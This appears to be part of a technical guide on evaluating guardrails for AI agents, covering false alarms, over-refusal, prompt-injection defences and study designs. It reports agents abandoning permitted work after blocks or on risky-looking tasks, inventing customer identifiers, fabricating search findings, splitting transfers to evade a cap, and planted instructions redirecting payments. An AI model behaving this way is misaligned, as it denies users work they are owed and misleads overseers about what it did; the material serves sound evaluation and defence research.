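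To find out whether a policy is too strict for a task, someone has to look for a way to complete the task that complies with it, as Davidovich and colleagues did for all 89 tasks. If there is one, the policy permits the task, although complying may still require much more work. If nobody can find one, the policy's owner has to choose between making an exception and giving the work to a person. Recording such a block as a false positive would lead an engineer to loosen a guardrail that already enforces the policy accurately.

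### Why guardrails stop harmless actions

StepGuard is a small, four-billion-parameter guard model that reads the user's request, the history and the proposed call before the call runs. Zheng and colleagues tested it on five benchmarks of recorded agent behaviour, then read all 575 of its errors. It missed something unsafe in 268 cases and raised a false alarm in 307. They attributed each false alarm to one main cause.

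| Cause of the mistaken alarm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless use of a sensitive tool | 134 | 43.6% |
| Suspicious input that the agent handled safely | 79 | 25.7% |
| Clumsy work mistaken for a safety risk | 64 | 20.8% |
| Authorised action outside the system | 10 | 3.3% |
| Broad but authorised scope | 5 | 1.6% |
| Other | 15 | 4.9% |

The model's prompt includes the instruction that sensitive tools are not automatically unsafe, but harmless uses of these tools are still the largest group of mistaken blocks, so the instruction wasn't enough. The second group comes from judging the situation instead of the agent's action. In a case that StepGuard got right, a user asks for a trading signal on Tesla shares and adds an instruction to publish an unsupported fraud allegation. The agent ignores the allegation and publishes only the verified signal. The input is malicious, but blocking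 the post would stop a harmless action.

These shares describe one model's errors on recorded examples. They don't measure how often a guardrail blocks harmless work in live use, where the mix of actions is different. When Zheng and colleagues put StepGuard in front of a working agent, its effect on legitimate work differed widely between two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, task completion was 89.7% without StepGuard and 90.7% with it. AgentHarm contains both harmless tasks and openly malicious requests. There, StepGuard lowered completion of the harmless tasks from 70.9% to 52.8%, and the score for malicious behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4. A competing guard, ShieldAgent, lowered the malicious score further, to 1.3, but also lowered completion of the harmless tasks to 18.7%.

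Some mistaken blocks result from a cautious setting. After its first stage of training, StepGuard classified 91.1% of unsafe examples correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. Further training that gave more weight to whichever class it was classifying less accurately brought these to 86.4% and 78.4%, so the guard raised fewer false alarms but missed more harm. Better training examples can improve the guard's overall accuracy. On one benchmark, adding harmless uses of the same sensitive tools to the first stage raised its score, which penalises both kinds of error, from 69.2 to 75.2.

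### When outside information looks like an attack

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Some guardrails look for these attacks by estimating how much outside text influenced a proposed action. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Influence Is Not Authority* that this signal can't show whether the user authorised the action. Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to Alice but doesn't give her account number. The agent has to look it up, so outside text influences the transfer, but the user chose Alice. If a planted instruction redirects the money to Mallory, outside text has influenced that transfer too, but the user didn't authorise it.

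Researchers built 24 cases in which the action, its effect and the user's permission stayed the same, and only the source of one value changed, from the user's request to a legitimate tool result. They rebuilt a guardrail's influence score from its published description and computed it with two language models. The score moved towards "attack" in all 24 cases with both models. Unauthorised actions scored closer to "attack" on average, so the score carries some information. But taking the value from a legitimate tool result shifted the score further, on average, than making the action unauthorised. With the threshold set so that no authorised action raised an alarm, the score caught only 25% of unauthorised actions with one model and 37.5% with the other.

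AgentWatcher, another guardrail, applies written rules to the most influential text. It did fairly well when the outside text agreed with the user, flagging 21 of 24 unauthorised actions and 4 of 24 authorised ones. When the outside text contradicted the user, it flagged all 48 actions, including the 24 that followed the user's instruction.

Ahad and colleagues also ran an agent on the same 200 inputs with and without AgentWatcher. With the monitor, attack success fell from 16% to 0%, and task completion fell from 60% to 28%. If both percentages cover all 200 inputs, 32 fewer attacks succeeded and the agent completed 64 fewer tasks. These were separate runs, so chance accounts for some of the difference, but probably not much, given its size. The way AgentWatcher enforces its verdicts may have reduced task completion further. When it raises a flag, it cancels the pending call and deletes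 the earlier tool results from the history, so a mistaken flag makes the agent lose information it had already gathered.

The live study used AttriGuard, which works out what the agent would have proposed if outside text had less control over it. Calls that match this reference pass automatically, and others may go to a stricter review. In tests on the 24 cases, the review blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls that reached it and 66% of the authorised ones. But a larger share of the unauthorised calls than of the authorised ones had already passed by matching the reference. Overall, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

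The live study had 420 runs. It combined 14 tasks with three kinds of outside text, with AttriGuard on and off, and repeated each combination five times.

| Outside text | AttriGuard | Runs that achieved the authorised effect | Runs with the unauthorised effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Off | 41 of 70 | 0 |
| Ordinary | On | 35 of 70 | 0 |
| Agrees with the user | Off | 60 of 70 | 0 |
| Agrees with the user | On | 52 of 70 | 0 |
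| Contradicts the user | Off | 38 of 70 | 17 |
| Contradicts the user | On | 47 of 70 | 2 |

Ahad and colleagues had predicted that AttriGuard would prevent the authorised effect more often when the outside text contradicted the request than when it agreed. They found the opposite. With contradictory text, AttriGuard prevented most of the unauthorised effects, and the authorised effect became more common, although the 95% interval for that change runs from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 39. In the other two conditions, which involved no attack, the authorised effect was less common with AttriGuard on.

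With contradictory text, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised proposals, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user had asked. It also blocked nine authorised proposals, and none of those nine runs achieved the authorised effect. This is probably because a mistaken block stops an action the task needs, while a correct block leaves that action available. But nine runs from a handful of tasks are weak evidence, and some might have failed anyway, since only 38 of 70 runs succeeded without AttriGuard.

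A reviewer should check directly whether the authorised effect occurred, because a general task score does not always show this. In 13 of the 420 runs, the benchmark's own checker passed the task although the effect had not occurred.

### Tasks that change as the agent works

Guardrails that set an agent's permissions in advance work poorly when the agent can't know at the start what it will need to do. This limitation seldom matters on AgentDojo, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 60 tasks in which the limitation always matters. The tasks cover shopping, code repositories and daily errands, and take 7.1 steps on average. Each includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a shop's checkout page may say that it has emailed a one-time code, so the agent has to open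 an inbox that the user never mentioned. Pairing the tasks with planted malicious instructions gives 560 attack cases.

These are the results for some of the ten defences they tested, with GPT-4o as the agent.

| Defence | What it does | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as untrusted | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
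| PromptGuard2 | Discards tool results it flags | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | Filters text that looks like an injection | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Tool Filter | Selects the permitted tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Updates tool permissions during the run | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Checks calls against an initial plan, with some revision | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Turns the request into a fixed program | 0% | 0% | 0% |

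Among these, the defences that stopped nearly all attacks also stopped much of the work, and an agent that can do very little is also unlikely to carry out an attack. Li and colleagues trace the losses to particular design choices. Tool Filter removes tools that seem irrelevant at the start but are needed later. PIGuard can't reliably tell a helpful instruction from a malicious one. When PromptGuard2 detects an injection, it discards the whole tool result, including information the agent needs. Progent makes small errors in assigning permissions, which add up over a long run until it has blocked almost every useful tool.

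Some mistaken blocks leave no denial in the log. If a guardrail removes the email tool before the run begins, an agent that needs email to complete a purchase cannot propose the call, and the reviewer sees only that it stopped at the checkout page. Reviewers should therefore list missing tools and any tool results that guardrails discarded, along with explicit refusals.

*AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark that reuses these tasks, gives some context for CaMeL's zero. It leaves CaMeL out of that part of its evaluation because CaMeL requires extensive policies written for each set of tasks. It also classifies the 60 tasks by how much the user specifies. The user specifies everything in 18 tasks. In 30, the agent has to find some value for itself, and in 12 it has to find out what action to take. Most of the tasks therefore depend on the kind of legitimate outside influence that Ahad and colleagues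 studied.

Other features of the experiment affect how far the losses generalise. Li and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because they otherwise stopped to ask. Some of the failed runs might have recovered if a person had been available to answer. The attacks were also weak against newer models. Without any defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of tasks, and only 0.9% of the attacks succeeded. DRIFT lowered those figures to 28.3% and 0.2%, which is a very poor trade-off unless the agent faces much stronger attacks than these.

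A guardrail can avoid heavy losses on such tasks. When Zheng and colleagues ran StepGuard on AgentDyn with a newer agent, completion fell from 73.3% to 66.7%, about four tasks in 60, while attack success fell from 21.2% to 9.3%. StepGuard judges each call in light of the history so far, so it doesn't depend on a plan made at the start. It let through far more attacks than DRIFT did in Li and colleagues' tests, but the two experiments used different agents.

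### Finding work the agent could still have done

A block usually affects one step of a task. To find abandoned work, a reviewer has to list the other steps and check each one.

1. Before reading what the agent did after the block, write down everything the user asked for as separate items.
2. Mark the items that can't be done without the blocked action.
3. For each remaining item, check that the agent still had a safe and permitted way to do it, with enough time and budget.
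4. Check the final files, messages or records to see whether the item is done. The agent's closing message doesn't count.
5. For each unfinished item, look in the record for the reason. The agent may have refused it, skipped it, tried and failed, or run out of budget.

Suppose the agent working in the repository stops after a hook blocks it from moving `deploy_demo.sh`. The block prevents that move and any updates to references to the file. The agent could still have moved the other scripts, updated their references, run the tests and told the user which file it had left behind. If it did none of this because it took the denial as a ban on the whole task, all of it is abandoned work. Accidentally breaking a reference after moving the other scripts would instead be an ordinary mistake.

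*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) defines this test formally. Let $h_t$ be the history before step $t$ of a task $e$, and let $\mathcal{A}^{\text{safe}}(h_t, e)$ be the set of next actions that break no rule and still leave a way to complete the task. An agent over-refuses if it fails an authorised task and, at some step where this set is not empty, it refuses, stops, gives an answer nobody can act on, or avoids a safe action that the task requires. The record must also show that the agent misjudged safety or permission, so failures of skill don't count. If the set is empty, the agent is deadlocked and is right to stop.

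The formal test applies to the task as a whole, so an agent that faces an impossible step could abandon everything else and still pass. The item-by-item checklist would detect this. Dai and Wang's definition of over-refusal also includes abandoning work that could continue after an unsafe step, and they found over-refusal in 19.3% of runs with their guardrail. Boundary-Bench's flat rate of early stops can't replace either method because it counts only short runs.

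Agents also abandon legitimate work when no external guardrail has blocked anything. Yang and colleagues wrote several versions of the same workflow, varying how risky the task looked independently of whether it was permitted. GPT-5.5 behaved safely on 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. Kimi K3 was equally safe and completed 58.7%, so this much caution isn't necessary for safety. Lack of skill probably explains little of the shortfall, since an "uncensored" version of the open model Qwen3.8-27B completed 90.2% of the risky-looking tasks, compared with 37.1% for the standard version. But it behaved safely on only 66.4% of the forbidden tasks, down from 97.4%. Because training alone can make an agent abandon permitted work, a reviewer who finds abandoned work after a block still needs runs without the guardrail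 to tell whether the block caused it.

### How the wording of a refusal affects giving up

Boundary-Bench and Dhuri's experiment left open whether explaining a refusal makes agents more likely to stop. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested this with a search tool in *Search Engines Never Say No*. They removed from a searchable index the passages needed to answer each of 557 questions. The tool then returned either irrelevant passages, as search tools normally do when the answer is missing, or one of several refusals. The agent's correct response was to say that the answer was unknown.

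The table shows how often agents gave up on these unanswerable questions, averaged over two sets of questions.

| What the tool returned | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages | 14% | 28% | 2% | 1% |
| The same passages with a low-confidence warning | 18% | 29% | | |
| A bare "no result" code | 90% | 50% | | |
| The code and a sentence of explanation | 94% | 57% | 3% | 4% |
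| The explanation and advice to search differently or answer "unknown" | 97% | 81% | 5% | 6% |

Wording mattered most for Haiku, which gave up far more often when the message said that "unknown" was an acceptable answer. The two stronger Claude models mostly ignored the refusals and answered from memory. After an explained refusal, they answered 39% of the questions correctly. A system prompt instruction to answer "unknown" when they had no evidence affected them more than the refusals did, and raised their average give-up rate to 17%. Search-R1, a model trained to search, almost never gave up after an explained refusal. In 72% of its wrong answers after refusals, its reasoning described a finding that the model had never been shown.

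These percentages won't carry over to permission checks, because a failed search differs from a forbidden action. But they show that some agents treat a refusal as a reason to stop, and those agents lose the most when the refusal is mistaken. Chandradevan and colleagues also tested an automatic detector that sometimes refused answerable questions. With it, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on one set of answerable questions fell from 32.0% to 28.3%. This suggests that a permission hook's denial message should name the one action it refuses and say that the agent may continue the rest of the task. A message that only advises the agent to stop could turn one mistaken block into an abandoned task.

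## Choosing what to measure

Labelling individual blocks shows a team which ones were mistaken, but not whether the guardrail makes the agent's work better or worse overall. That requires measuring whole runs, because a guardrail's accuracy on single calls is weak evidence of how runs end.

### Why accuracy on single calls isn't enough

Suppose a hypothetical guard blocks 95% of harmful calls but also 2% of harmless ones. If 10 of the 3,000 calls in 100 runs of 30 calls each are harmful, the guard classifies about 98% of the calls correctly, but it makes about 60 mistaken blocks and only 9 or 10 correct ones.

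Longer runs are more likely to include a mistaken block. If $f$ is the share of harmless calls that the guard blocks, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken block in a run with $n$ harmless calls is $1-(1-f)^n$. With $f$ at 2%, that is 10% for five calls and 45% for thirty. Real errors tend to cluster, since a guard that wrongly blocks a command once will probably block it again, so the mistaken blocks are concentrated in fewer runs.

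The formula still doesn't give the number of failed runs, because a mistaken block may delay a run by only a minute and a correct one may still end the task. Replays can't give that number either. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites an earlier replay in which generic monitoring rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks on AgentDojo and 29.3% of its harmless runs. The recorded agents never received those flags, so the replay can't show how many of the harmless runs would have failed.

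### Four ways a run can end

A run finishes the task if the final files or records match what the user asked for, and it does harm if at least one harmful or unauthorised action takes effect. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the number of runs with each of the four combinations of finishing or not and doing harm or not, and $n$ their total.

| | No harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | $a$: finished safely | $b$: finished with harm |
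| Unfinished | $c$: unfinished but safe | $d$: unfinished with harm |

Three of the basic rates divide by all runs:

$$\text{task success}=\frac{a+b}{n}\qquad \text{safe success}=\frac{a}{n}\qquad \text{harm rate}=\frac{b+d}{n}$$

The over-refusal rate should be calculated only over runs whose task is authorised, safe and possible, because an agent can't over-refuse any other task. If there are $m$ such runs and the agent over-refuses in $r$ of them, the rate is $r/m$. The four counts don't include $r$, so a reviewer has to find it in the logs.

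In this invented comparison, each arm (experimental condition) has 100 runs, 90 of which have a task that is authorised, safe and possible.

| | Without guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Finished safely | 60 | 52 |
| Finished with harm | 20 | 4 |
| Unfinished but safe | 12 | 41 |
| Unfinished with harm | 8 | 3 |
| Task success | 80% | 56% |
| Safe success | 60% | 52% |
| Harm rate | 28% | 7% |
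| Over-refusal | 3 of 90 (3%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |

The guardrail removed three-quarters of the harmful runs, but the agent safely finished eight fewer tasks. Task success alone overstates the loss at 24 runs, because 16 of those had finished by doing harm. The harm rate alone does not show the loss at all. A team could also accurately report that the share of finished runs that were safe rose from 75% to 93%, but it rose because far fewer runs finished. Whether 21 fewer harmful runs are worth eight lost tasks depends on the value of each outcome, which these rates don't measure.

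### Deciding what counts as harm

Harm rates per action can mislead in the same way, because a guardrail changes how many actions take effect. In the airline test of the NOMOS gate, the gate sharply reduced the share of changes that broke the policy, but it also cut the number of changes from 353 to 116. A gate that admitted one harmless change and refused everything else would have a violation rate of 0%. Yu and colleagues therefore also counted violations per run, which fell from 0.94 to 0.01, so the gate reduced the number of violations as well as their share.

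In their retail test, task success barely changed, while safe success rose from 41.0% to 47.8%. The benchmark's scorer had given full marks to 52 unguarded runs that broke the policy. The gain in safe success depends on how one reads the policy's rule about customer confirmation. If a single "yes" can cover several changes announced together, unguarded safe success was already 47.1%, and the gain shrinks to 0.7 points, well within noise. The airline gain, from 32.4% to 47.6%, persists under both readings. A team should decide how to read ambiguous rules before it looks at the results.

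The rules used to score harm should also be separate from the rules the guardrail enforces. Yu and colleagues wrote a second set by hand for scoring. With it, they found 40 violations in the guarded retail runs, and 21 of them were of two clauses that the gate had no rule for. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that checks an agent's plan with a theorem prover before the run and blocks any call that breaks a formal specification. The researchers scored violations against the same specifications that the system enforces, so its perfect record shows that the blocking works, but not that the specifications capture the whole policy, although the team did check them clause by clause.

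### The Verifier Tax

The review by Dantas and colleagues includes a customer-service result in which guardrails blocked 94% of unsafe actions but agents finished very little work safely. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) is the source of that result. It used 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. Two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, attempted each task three times under each of three conditions, for 2,970 runs in total.

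In the first arm, the model called its tools directly. In the second, the same model also served as a planner, which chose the next step, and a verifier, which could reject the proposed action and give a reason. The third arm added the policy's rules to the verifier's prompt. The agent had to revise a rejected action, with up to three attempts per turn. If the verifier rejected all three, the scaffold let the last one through. This happened in only 28 runs, and ending those runs as failures would have changed one result.

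This table compares the first arm with the third.

| Model and tasks | Task success, no gate | Task success, gate | Safe success, no gate | Safe success, gate | Tokens, relative to no gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8× |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.6× |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.2× |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0× |

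Safe success didn't fall in any of the four settings, but it was close to zero without the gate, so it could not have fallen much. The gate stopped many bad actions, roughly doubled or tripled the number of tokens used, and produced hardly any additional safe work. That is a poor result, but it doesn't show that the gate destroys safe work.

Sah and colleagues mainly blame the agents, which they say can't find a compliant alternative after a rejection. But their figures make the case for blaming rejections look weak. Across both guarded arms, runs with a rejection and no tool error reached the goal 18.7% of the time, and runs with neither reached it only 21.3% of the time. Runs with both did much worse, at 7.7%, but harder tasks may produce more rejections and more tool errors.

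The violations that the gate missed probably matter more. In one unguarded retail run, the customer didn't want to give identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The lookup succeeded, and the benchmark scored the run as a success. Sah and colleagues found invented identifiers like these in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs, pooled over the three arms, though elsewhere they give the same figure as a share of its unsafe successes. If it is a share of runs, at least nine in ten guarded runs contained an invented identifier. The 94% interception rate for the same model and tasks can hardly include these, because the verifier issued only about 2,500 rejections in the whole experiment and would have needed several times that many. It judged the text of each proposal and had no reliable way to check where an identifier came from. Sah and colleagues propose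 a gate that rejects any identifier that doesn't appear earlier in the session record.

They also split task success into safe and unsafe success, which leaves out runs that did harm and then failed. GPT-OSS-20B's unsafe success rate on retail was about 21%, but if invented identifiers did occur in 93.7% of runs, the harm rate was more than four times as high.

The paper's subtitle calls the trade-off "horizon dependent", but the experiment varied the number of turns agents could use, not the length of the tasks. With GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks, the gate lowered task success from 16.0% to 9.3% with a limit of five turns, but success was nearly the same with and without it at fifteen. With GLM-4-9B, the gap grew from 0.7 points at ten turns to 3.4 at thirty, though even 3.4 points is within the variation between repeats. A separate set of retail runs with GPT-OSS-20B raised the limit from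 10 turns to 80. Task success stopped improving at 30 turns, and safe success stayed near zero throughout. These results don't show how a gate affects longer tasks.

### Whether later experiments found the same

Dantas and colleagues, who last searched for new studies in August 2026, found no independent replication and rated the certainty of the finding "Very Low". In their scheme, that means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the published one. They also describe the finding as enforcement reducing safe success, which the table above doesn't support.

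As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a rerun of the same set-up. Several teams have since tested other gates on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with mixed results. Yu et al.'s gate raised safe success, as described above. He et al. tested existing guardrails with Claude Opus 4.6 on 114 retail tasks and found the same pattern as in the invented table.

| Guardrail | Violations | Task success | Safe success |
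|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 53.5% | 46.5% |
| AgentSpec | 13 | 44.7% | 37.7% |
| Agent Behavioral Contracts | 13 | 35.1% | 29.8% |
| Soteria | 0 | 90.4% | 90.4% |

AgentSpec is the rule system from the money-transfer example, and Agent Behavioral Contracts checks conditions before and after each call. Each task ran once, so AgentSpec's loss of ten safely finished tasks could partly be chance. The loss of 19 with Agent Behavioral Contracts is harder to attribute to chance. But on airline tasks, AgentSpec raised safe success from 52% to 56% with the same model and from 34% to 50% with GPT-5.4-mini. Soteria's large gain may come from its plan, which still gives the agent a next step after a block.

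*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller trade-off with five Qwen models. A gate with bare denials cut the share of runs that a judge model flagged from 9.7% to 5.6%, but it also cut task success from 72.7% to 68.9%. Together, these results suggest that guardrails do not always reduce safe success. Whether it rises or falls depends on the guardrail, the agent and the tasks, so a team has to measure its own combination.

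### Attempts and effects

When a guardrail works well, there is little visible harm, so it is easy to forget how often the agent still attempts forbidden actions. The attempt rate is the share of runs in which the agent proposes at least one forbidden action, and the effect rate is the share in which at least one such action takes effect.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) measured both attempted and completed violations in a simulated bank. The policy capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a payment to get around the cap. In one set of runs the bank blocked forbidden transfers, and in another it recorded them and let them through. On requests that required some arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of the blocked runs and completed one in 41% of the permissive runs.

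The 41% comes from runs in which the bank enforced nothing, so it doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that enforcement suppressed nearly half of the unsafe attempts. In their own example, the model was asked to move $2,000 and proposed one transfer of $2,000 in the blocking bank but two of $1,000 in the permissive one. The prompts were identical and the model ran without random sampling, so its first call should have been the same in both. Something else apparently differed between the two sets of runs, and it may explain the difference in unsafe attempts. The paper also gives the number of scenarios behind these rates as 50 in one place and 100 in another.

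A sounder method counts attempts, blocks and effects in each arm. Yu and colleagues did this for the NOMOS gate on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 288 attacked runs per arm. Without the gate, the agent attempted the attacker's action in 142 runs and the attack succeeded in 134. With the gate, the agent attempted the action in 122 runs, the gate blocked it every time, and no attack succeeded. The gate therefore prevented about 134 successful attacks, the difference between the arms. The number of blocks doesn't measure this, because some attempts fail on their own and the agent doesn't make the same attempts in both arms.

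Even these counts missed some payments the user had not asked for. In 8 of the 288 guarded runs, the agent responded to the planted instructions by paying someone already in the user's transaction history, and the benchmark didn't score these as successful attacks.

### Costs

For every run, a team should also record the tokens used, the elapsed time, the tool calls proposed and executed, the delay each check adds, and the number of times a person had to answer. Averages don't show how bad the worst runs are. For GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, median token use rose from about 43,000 in the unguarded arm to 83,000 in Sah and colleagues' third arm, which had a gate and a planner, while the 95th percentile rose from 129,000 to 335,000. Part of the increase came from the planner rather than the gate.

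Delay depends heavily on the type of check. In Yu and colleagues' tests, airline conversations took an average of 20.1 seconds without a guardrail, 21.3 with their rule-based gate, and 37.1 with a language model as verifier. The verifier also added 347 model calls over 250 conversations.

Benchmarks rarely measure the burden of interruptions, because simulated customers answer at once and never get annoyed. Missing confirmation accounted for 61% of the NOMOS gate's refusals on airline tasks and 84% on retail tasks. Only the customer can confirm an action, so in real use much of this gate's burden would fall on customers, and a token count would not measure it.

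Dividing the total cost of all runs by the number that finished safely combines cost and outcome in one measure. The total should include unfinished runs, because someone pays for them too. The figures below are calculated this way from He and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 4.6 on the retail tasks.

| Guardrail | Cost per task | Cost per safely finished task |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.37 | $0.80 |
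| AgentSpec | $0.38 | $1.01 |
| Soteria | $0.64 | $0.71 |

Soteria has a lower cost per safely completed task than AgentSpec, even though AgentSpec adds almost nothing to the cost of each attempted task and Soteria adds much more. On airline tasks, however, the cost per safely completed task was $0.90 with Soteria and $0.61 with no guardrail. This measure would also reveal cases like the one in Boundary-Bench where cost tripled while the success rate stayed about the same.

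### Five measures from robot guardrails

A team that wants a short list of measures can borrow one from research on embodied agents, which control a robot or a simulated body. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six guardrails on the same household agent in a simulator. The agent received 300 safe instructions and 300 unsafe ones, with the unsafe ones disguised by five kinds of jailbreak (wording designed to get past a model's refusals). The paper reports five measures.

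- The bypass rate is the share of unsafe runs in which the guardrail never intervenes.
- The hazard success rate is the share of unsafe runs that end in the physical harm.
- The false positive rate is the share of safe instructions that the guardrail intercepts.
- The task completion rate is the share of safe tasks that the agent completes.
- The latency ratio is the average time per safe task with the guardrail, divided by the time without it.

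These are some of the results with GPT-4o as the agent's planner. Llama Guard and EMBGuard are trained classifiers, and in these tests they read the text of the agent's plan.

| Guardrail | Bypass | Hazard success | False positives | Completion | Latency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.7% | | 64.8% | 1.00 |
| AgentSpec | 80.5% | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% | 1.03 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 44.4% | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% | 0.96–1.15 |
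| EMBGuard | 38.0% | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% | 0.96–1.15 |
| RoboSafe | 7.2% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% | 4.45 |

RoboSafe has by far the lowest hazard rate, but it also intercepts 91% of safe instructions, which leaves the robot nearly useless. Anyone who looked only at the two columns on unsafe runs would still choose it.

The bypass rate doesn't predict harm well. Another guardrail, RoboGuard, had a bypass rate of 82.1%, slightly worse than AgentSpec's, but a hazard rate of 23.9%. That is 24 percentage points below the unguarded agent's rate, although RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of unsafe runs. Either the count of interventions is incomplete or the runs varied for other reasons.

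The latency ratio can also understate the delay a guardrail adds, because a blocked run ends early. One version of EMBGuard scored 0.96, which makes the guarded agent look faster than the unguarded one. Wang, Wang and colleagues timed the guardrails separately and found that RoboSafe's checks took 22.8 seconds per safe task, while AgentSpec's took almost no time.

These five measures can't show how often each of the four joint outcomes occurs, because the benchmark measures hazards only on unsafe instructions and completion only on safe ones. A robot that makes the coffee as asked but leaves the stove on would count as a success. To catch such cases, a team has to check its ordinary tasks for harm too.

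## Designing a comparison of guarded and unguarded runs

To tell how a guardrail affects an agent's success rate or harm rate, a team needs to know how the same agent would have done on the same tasks without the guardrail.

### One task, two possible results

For task $i$, let $Y_i(1)$ be the result with the guardrail and $Y_i(0)$ the result without it. The result can be any measure, such as 1 for a task finished safely and 0 for anything else. The causal effect of the guardrail on that task is

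$$\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$$

Statisticians call the two values potential outcomes, because any single run produces only one of them. When a guarded agent fails to tidy the repository, the log records that $Y_i(1)=0$ but not the value of $Y_i(0)$. The guardrail caused the failure only if $Y_i(0)=1$.

A second run without the guardrail only partly shows the guardrail's effect, because the same agent can do well on a task once and badly the next time. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in web applications, includes an expense task on which one model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, with nothing changed. It is therefore better to define the effect on task $i$ as the difference between average outcomes over many runs, $\tau_i=\mathbb{E}[Y_i(1)]-\mathbb{E}[Y_i(0)]$, and then average $\tau_i$ over the tasks the agent will meet in real use.

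Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, split this average into gains and losses. They ran agents with and without a critic, a small model that predicts during a run whether the agent will fail. When it predicts failure, the scaffold either undoes the last action or adds a warning. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that fail without the critic and $r$ the share of those that succeed with it. Let $d$ be the share of the remaining tasks, which succeed without the critic, that fail with it. The change in the success rate is then

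$$\Delta = p\,r-(1-p)\,d$$

In a 50-task pilot on simulated household tasks, one agent had $p=89\%$, $r=12\%$ and $d=56\%$, a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. The critic had more successful runs to disrupt on a set of questions that the agents usually answered correctly. It lowered one model's success rate on those questions from 64% to 38%, although it was very good at telling failing runs from successful ones (AUROC of 0.94 across all models, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing).

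The formula gives the right net change, but $r$ and $d$ also reflect chance. Suppose an agent has an 11% chance of success on every task and runs twice without a critic. About 11% of the tasks that failed the first time will succeed the second time, and about 89% of those that succeeded will fail. These changes will look like rescues and disruptions in the table, even though no critic intervened. A team therefore can't conclude from the table alone that the guardrail caused a particular task to fail.

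### Why blocked harmful calls are not prevented harms

Suppose a guardrail blocks a harmful call in 100 runs. Without it, the agent would have done lasting harm in 70 of them. In the other 30, the call would have had no effect, or the agent would have noticed the mistake and reversed it. With the guardrail, the agent still causes the harm another way in 20 runs. The guardrail therefore reduces the number of runs with lasting harm by 50, half of what a count of blocks suggests.

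Agents correct themselves often enough to affect the comparison. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated back office for an online shop and collected 62 failed runs on tasks that the agent failed consistently. They restored the state before a random step, repeated the agent's own action and let the agent continue. It then succeeded 27.7% of the time, although nobody had corrected anything. Counting every success after an intervention would wrongly attribute recoveries like these to the intervention. They therefore subtract the success rate after such a placebo, in which the agent's own action is repeated, from the success rate after each real intervention.

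Their figure is about failed tasks, so it doesn't show how often agents reverse a harmful action. That rate is presumably close to zero for a payment or a sent email, but it could be high for an edit to a file under version control.

### Four designs

| Design | What the team does | Cost | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs on matched tasks | Runs each task from the start in both arms | Two full sets of runs, times the number of repeats | The whole effect, including any change before the first block | Small effects, unless there are many repeats |
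| Repeated runs from one snapshot | Does the same, starting every run from one saved copy of the environment | The same, plus the work of saving and restoring | The whole effect on each task, without differences in the starting state | Small effects, because the model still varies |
| Replay | Passes recorded calls through the guardrail | Very little, since no agent runs | Which recorded calls the guardrail would block | Everything the agent would have done after a block |
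| Fork at the first block | Continues a blocked run with the block enforced and with it lifted | Only the remainder of the blocked runs | How the block changes the end of the run | Any effect that starts before the block |

Separate runs are the simplest design to set up, but they are noisy. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents on the same 500 tasks ten times in each of twelve configurations, for 60,000 runs. Within each configuration, the success rates of the best and worst passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which should make a model produce the same output each time, didn't remove the variation. Two runs on the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their text, and a small difference in wording could lead to a different first command and then a different result.

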